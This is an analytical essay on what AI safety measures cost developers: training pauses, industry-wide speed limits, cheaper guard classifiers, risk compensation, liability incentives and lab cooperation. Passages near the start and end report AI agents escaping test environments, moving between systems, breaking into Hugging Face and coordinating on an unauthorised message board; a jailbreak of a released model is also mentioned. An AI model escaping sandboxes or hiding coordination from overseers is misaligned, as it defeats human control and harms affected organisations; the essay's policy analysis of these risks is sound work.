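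The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI's agents then found weaknesses that let them escape their test environments and move between systems. Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that one of these weaknesses was in Brotli, a free data compression tool that many companies use.

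These cases show that companies can shorten parts of a pause by sharing fixes and designs. Every company that uses Brotli can install the repaired version. The next developer could probably build an escape classifier faster if Anthropic published its design. But OpenAI's agents also found errors in how the company had set up its own services, which no outside tool could have corrected in advance.

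Neither company has published a figure for what the pauses cost. OpenAI said in late November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

Anthropic's November decision to delay a training run allows a rough estimate of what a delay costs. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. If the model would have added 20% to sales and its launch slips by the full six weeks, the delay would cost about $1.6 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or 2% of the $81.3 billion that it raised when it listed its shares on 19 November. The loss may be smaller, since Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that should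 recover some of the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release of the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Anthropic had no large business then, so the same delay would cost it far more today.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. The company's reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

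Gan's results support part of Anthropic's argument. One lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and the lab that slows down loses much of its chance at the prize. But in Gan's main scenario, one lab's restraint still lowers the danger. Anthropic's argument also assumes that the developers who keep going are more careless than the one that stops. Gan can't test this because all three labs in the model have the same safety effort. Gan finds that rivals may speed up slightly when one lab slows a little, if the prize is small compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins. Anthropic's claim is therefore possible, but it depends on who the rivals are and what they stand to gain.

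By August, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have swapped positions on slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI slowing down while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause like this.

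The November delay goes further, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. Mowshowitz read the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay casts some doubt on that reading. The delay is only six weeks, so Anthropic may not expect to lose its position. The decision shows that a company will sometimes accept a short delay alone, but it is little evidence about whether one would accept a long delay.

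### Whether everyone should slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. One signatory added that this works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

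Amodei has since asked for an extra year or two. Each year would cost the invented firm about $10 billion in sales. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delays arrival by up to a year lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That reduction would be worth far more than $10 billion if the scenario were even roughly right. The delay would be worth much less to someone who thinks the risk is a few percent, or that safety research is making little progress.

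The law Amodei now proposes includes a speed limit. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. On the same day, OpenAI proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the cap to be raised as safety methods improve.

Others see no need for a common rule. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that companies do sometimes wait without being forced, but they have less reason to wait when the dangers fall mostly on outsiders. President Trump rejects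 limits more broadly. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he promised never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the White House Accord.

China is less likely to overtake a slower United States than the common objection to delays suggests, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). The article estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, and adds two months because US companies keep their best models private for longer. Part of China's progress comes from following closely, for example by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. If US companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have about six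 months less of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

Limiting research is riskier than delaying a release, because Chinese developers would keep advancing while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk expects this to take a sizable part of the US lead but not all of it. Gan's formula gives some support, since it implies that halving research computing would set progress back only about four months. If US companies stopped completely for a year and Chinese companies didn't, a nine-month lead would disappear, and a lead of 13 or 14 months would nearly be gone. Gaining an extra year or two would therefore require slower progress over a longer period or an agreement with China.

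The argument about delayed releases may also weaken as US companies get better at blocking distillation. Anthropic's early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data outsiders can harvest by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they'll also depend less on new American models, so delaying a release will slow them less.

A slowdown can also cost less than it seems because the chips it frees can serve customers or run safety research, as some of OpenAI's did in August. To replace the 20% of sales that a new model would have brought, the invented firm would have to sell 20% more answers from its existing model, which would take less than a fifth of its research chips. It may well find buyers, since companies such as Anthropic say they have more demand than they can serve.

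The weak point of this argument is that companies could already move those chips to customers but choose not to, presumably because they expect research to earn more over time. Part of that expected gain comes from a bigger market with better products, which a slowdown postpones for everyone. The rest comes from taking business from rivals, which companies would not need to spend on under a common rule. Redirecting chips could therefore make a shared slowdown fairly cheap for companies, but a company that slows alone still risks falling behind its rivals.

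A common rule would need a measurable limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies would agree not to go past a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki concedes that training a model to reason can make it more capable without changing the score, so a company could obey the limit and still gain an advantage over its competitors.

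The companies would also need legal permission and a way to detect cheating. Gan notes that even the meetings on safety standards planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns. Each company would still have an incentive to cheat, because secretly speeding up while the others keep to the limit improves its chance of winning the prize.

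## Whether cheaper measures displace the costly ones

Guard classifiers now need a small fraction of the computing they once did, so a developer that runs one has money and chips left over. The developer could spend them on measures that are still expensive, such as protecting model weights or delaying a release. It could also keep the savings, or rely on the classifier and sell a more dangerous model.

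### A limited budget for safety

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it for the same sacrifice. They can also persuade the developer to accept a bigger sacrifice, which at the extreme means not releasing a model whose risks it can't reduce.

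A cheaper classifier is a better technique because it leaves more money for other safety measures. Suppose the invented firm will spend at most $4 billion a year on safety. The older classifier cost $3.6 billion and left $0.4 billion for everything else. The newer one costs $150 million and leaves $3.85 billion. In this model, the firm automatically spends what is left on whichever measures reduce risk most per dollar, so cheap measures help pay for costly ones.

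Redwood Research describes two situations where the model works well. In one, the developer shares the concerns of safety advocates but has to hurry, perhaps because a careless competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less, but employees who care more can bargain with it, for instance by threatening to quit. The developer agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees choose which ones.

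The model fails when a developer pays for safety mainly to satisfy people who judge it differently than the developer does. Employees may object to whatever they happened to read about. Outside assessors have to concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience, and lawmakers have to choose verifiable measures in advance. The developer then looks for the cheapest way to satisfy these people, which may be what Redwood Research calls "safety theater". A free classifier could even make matters worse, because it is easy to announce and critics who are satisfied with it may stop asking for security they can't see.

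Redwood Research expects both kinds of situation to occur. Where the model fails, Redwood suggests asking for measures that a company can be made to adopt and favoring techniques that still work when the company is half-hearted about them.

### Three uses for one saving

Suppose the invented firm switches to the newer classifier, which protects as well as the old one and frees $3.45 billion a year. Each year the firm faces a 2% chance of a disaster from misuse of its public model and a 2% chance of one from theft of its weights. The classifier stops nine misuse disasters in ten, so without it the misuse risk would be 20%. The firm has also held back a stronger model, which would be twice as dangerous in the wrong hands, because the old classifier made it too expensive to sell.

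| What the firm does | Risk from misuse | Risk from theft | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends the saving on security, which halves the risk of theft | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Keeps the saving | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Releases the stronger model behind the cheap classifier | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Releases the stronger model and also spends the saving on security | 4% | 1% | 5% |

These percentages are invented, but they show that a firm can put all its savings into security and still end up with more risk than before. To release the stronger model without adding to the misuse risk, the firm would need a classifier that stops 95% of disasters instead of 90%.

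There is little direct evidence that developers spend the savings from cheaper measures on costlier ones. Developers did move resources into security and monitoring in 2026, but OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that alarm mattered more than spare money.

A company with more customers than it can serve can more easily keep the savings from cheaper safety measures than spend them on costly ones, since it can sell the freed computing at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. Many of the harms that weight security and delays are meant to prevent are of this kind.

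Anthropic provides the best evidence that better safeguards lead to riskier releases. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought then that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. "That is the core of why we have been able to release Fable," the company's head of product management, Dianne Penn, says in Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*

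The safeguards held up less well than Anthropic had hoped. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But within weeks, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models had returned by 1 July, and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

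It isn't clear whether this release raised total risk, because nobody knows how many attacks the classifiers stop or what attackers would have used instead. Anthropic also said that its safeguards had become more robust, not that they had become cheaper. Cheaper safeguards would have the same effect only at a company that had held a model back because guarding it cost too much.

### When people use a safer system more dangerously

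Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. The post *Notes on risk compensation* works out when it cancels the benefit of safety work. A lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the lab's expected benefit is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe, in the lab's view. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, which gives a probability of survival of

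P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is 1 and safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab raises C from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival falls from 61% to 47%. The lab had been holding back out of fear, and the extra safety work removed much of its reason to do so.

The result changes once extra capability stops being useful. If the lab gains nothing from raising C above 3, then doubling S again, from 4 to 8, leaves C unchanged and raises the probability of survival to 69%. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. Early improvements in safety led to more flying and more crashes, because few people would fly if aeroplanes crashed as often as the earliest ones did. Later improvements mostly made each flight safer.

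Studies of whether people take more risks when they are protected give mixed results. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset safer cars by driving more dangerously, but *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, says that later research proved his results wrong. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that people offered a daily pill against HIV did not take more sexual risks. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men rode faster with a bicycle helmet, another that found no effect on speed, and a pooled analysis that found helmets reduced injuries.

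The evidence for risk compensation is strongest in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. AI developers probably resemble racing drivers more than cyclists, because they also compete for a prize. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of such a contest, in which a breakthrough that makes alignment cheaper can leave total risk unchanged because each company uses it to build something more powerful. In the model, risk falls only if alignment becomes so cheap that companies reach the highest performance they can afford. Safety research therefore helps most when companies care little about safety, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can.

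How much this matters for AI depends on how much developers are holding back. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that they were hardly holding back, so safety work had almost no caution to displace. The reply was that this was mostly true but would probably change as systems became more dangerous. It has since changed. In 2026 OpenAI shelved a finished model and paused training, and Anthropic delayed its next flagship, so a cheap fix could now lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back.

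*Notes on risk compensation* suggests two ways to limit the effect. Researchers can concentrate on systems that developers would deploy anyway, rather than those they are holding back only out of fear. Governments can combine better safety methods with a limit on capability, as a common rule would.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take the worry much further in *AI Safety*, arguing that safety work makes the outcome worse if a serious AI failure is certain to happen eventually, failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, and safety work postpones the first one. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They reject the hope that safety will outpace danger, because safety depends on fallible people, the last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest, and one brief lapse is enough for a serious failure.

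The argument depends on failure being close to certain. It also applies much better to a classifier that lets a company sell a stronger model than to measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Those measures include a cap on outgoing data that makes weights slow to steal and an alarm that stops an agent before it reaches a second company.

### What customers' losses make a provider spend

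A developer might also pay for safety because its customers lose money when the model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this using game theory, where each company chooses the most profitable option given what the others do. In the paper's setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, not the provider.

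The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates its fees. Each firm can add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that each addition of training data reduces accidents by less than the one before, and that extra data never makes the AI model less useful. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

The provider invests in making its model safer because this saves its customers money, which lets it charge them more. One round of training helps every customer, so the return grows with the number of customers and with the provider's bargaining power. But the provider gets only part of what its customers save, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. The competing firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals.

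The firms also cut back when the provider does more. Each collects

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

training examples of its own, where k_m is the total it would want if it had to do all the work, n is the number the provider collects, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the provider's examples suit the firm's purposes. Suppose a firm wants 10,000 examples and ρ is one half. If the provider collects a million, they are worth 1,000 of the firm's own, so the firm collects 9,000 instead of 10,000. Its chatbot is exactly as safe as before. Total safety starts to rise only when the provider collects more than 100 million.

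This is a precise version of the case where developers keep the saving. It implies that free safety data may change who does the work without making products safer.

| Policy | When it raises total safety in Tsoy's model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that set a minimum for the provider | When the minimum exceeds what the firms would have reached anyway | The provider may leave the market |
| Audits that set a minimum for the firms' products | When the minimum exceeds what they would have chosen | Firms may stop using the model |
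| Higher fines for accidents | Generally | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidies to the firms | While they still pay for some training themselves | Public spending |
| Subsidies to the provider | Once the firms have stopped paying for their own | Public spending |

Making the provider share the firms' existing liability changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents the liability covers. Otherwise, it can reduce investment by making the business less profitable.

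Subsidies have to target safety itself. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing can make AI less safe if the effort needed to secure a system grows fast enough as its performance improves.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so real audits and fines would probably do less. A bigger limitation is that Tsoy leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has little reason to fund protecting the model's weights from theft by a foreign state. This kind of market pressure may therefore help fund refusal training and classifiers but not the costliest measures.

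### Expensive safeguards for the most dangerous work

A developer could afford some very costly safeguards by using them rarely, as in the earlier example of a hundredfold safeguard on 0.1% of actions, which adds about 10% to total costs. In general, a safeguard that multiplies the cost of an action by m and covers a share f of all actions adds

f × (m − 1)

to the total. The money might pay for repeated checks by several monitors, or for a slower model that its makers have vetted more heavily.

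In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen suggests two ways to find the right 0.1%. One is to learn which tasks matter most. Some are fairly obvious, such as work on building and deploying the next leading model, or moving a large company's database. Customers might identify others by choosing to pay for a more reliable agent. The other is to reorganise work so that the dangerous part is small, as companies already do when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send requests. Gooen adds that governments could require approved agents for certain decisions in AI development.

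The extra cost rises quickly if the developer can't pick out the dangerous actions precisely. Covering 1% of actions to be sure of including the dangerous 0.1% would raise it to 99%, and covering the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes on for a second look would raise it to about 545%.

The benefit depends on how concentrated the danger is. Suppose the safeguard removes 99% of the danger from the actions it covers. If 0.1% of actions carry 90% of the danger, covering them removes about 89% of the total. If the danger is spread evenly, covering 0.1% of actions removes only about 0.1% of it, even though the developer's costs still rise by a tenth. Gooen doubts that the danger is spread so widely, as long as developers make a decent effort to contain it.

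OpenAI's experience gives some reason for doubt, because its agents began using their unauthorised message board during a training run, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An agent or a malicious user could also split a dangerous job into steps that each look ordinary. The proposal therefore seems best suited to work known beforehand to be important, such as changing the code that trains the next model. It works poorly against misuse by the public, because a user can ask for dangerous help in any conversation.

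### What rival laboratories can share

Competing developers could also share some of the costs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists several forms of joint work, including shared tests, incident reports, exchange of alignment methods and pooled computing. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. Shared tests and methods save each company from inventing its own, and incident reports can keep one company from repeating another's mistake.

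Pooled computing helps a small developer run tests it couldn't otherwise afford, but the group uses just as many chips. Each company still has to fit a shared method to its own model, guard its own weights and pay its own monitors. Closer cooperation might raise security costs, because more outsiders would handle unreleased models.

Like a common rule, an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold would protect each company from losing sales to the others. But US antitrust law is an obstacle, since a joint pause can look like competitors agreeing to restrict output. The law also forbids fixing prices and dividing up markets, and it can penalise competitors for exchanging sensitive information. The paper argues that the possibility of an investigation may be enough to deter companies from lawful cooperation, and proposes legal protection for joint safety work. Shared tests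 would probably need that protection less than a shared pause would.
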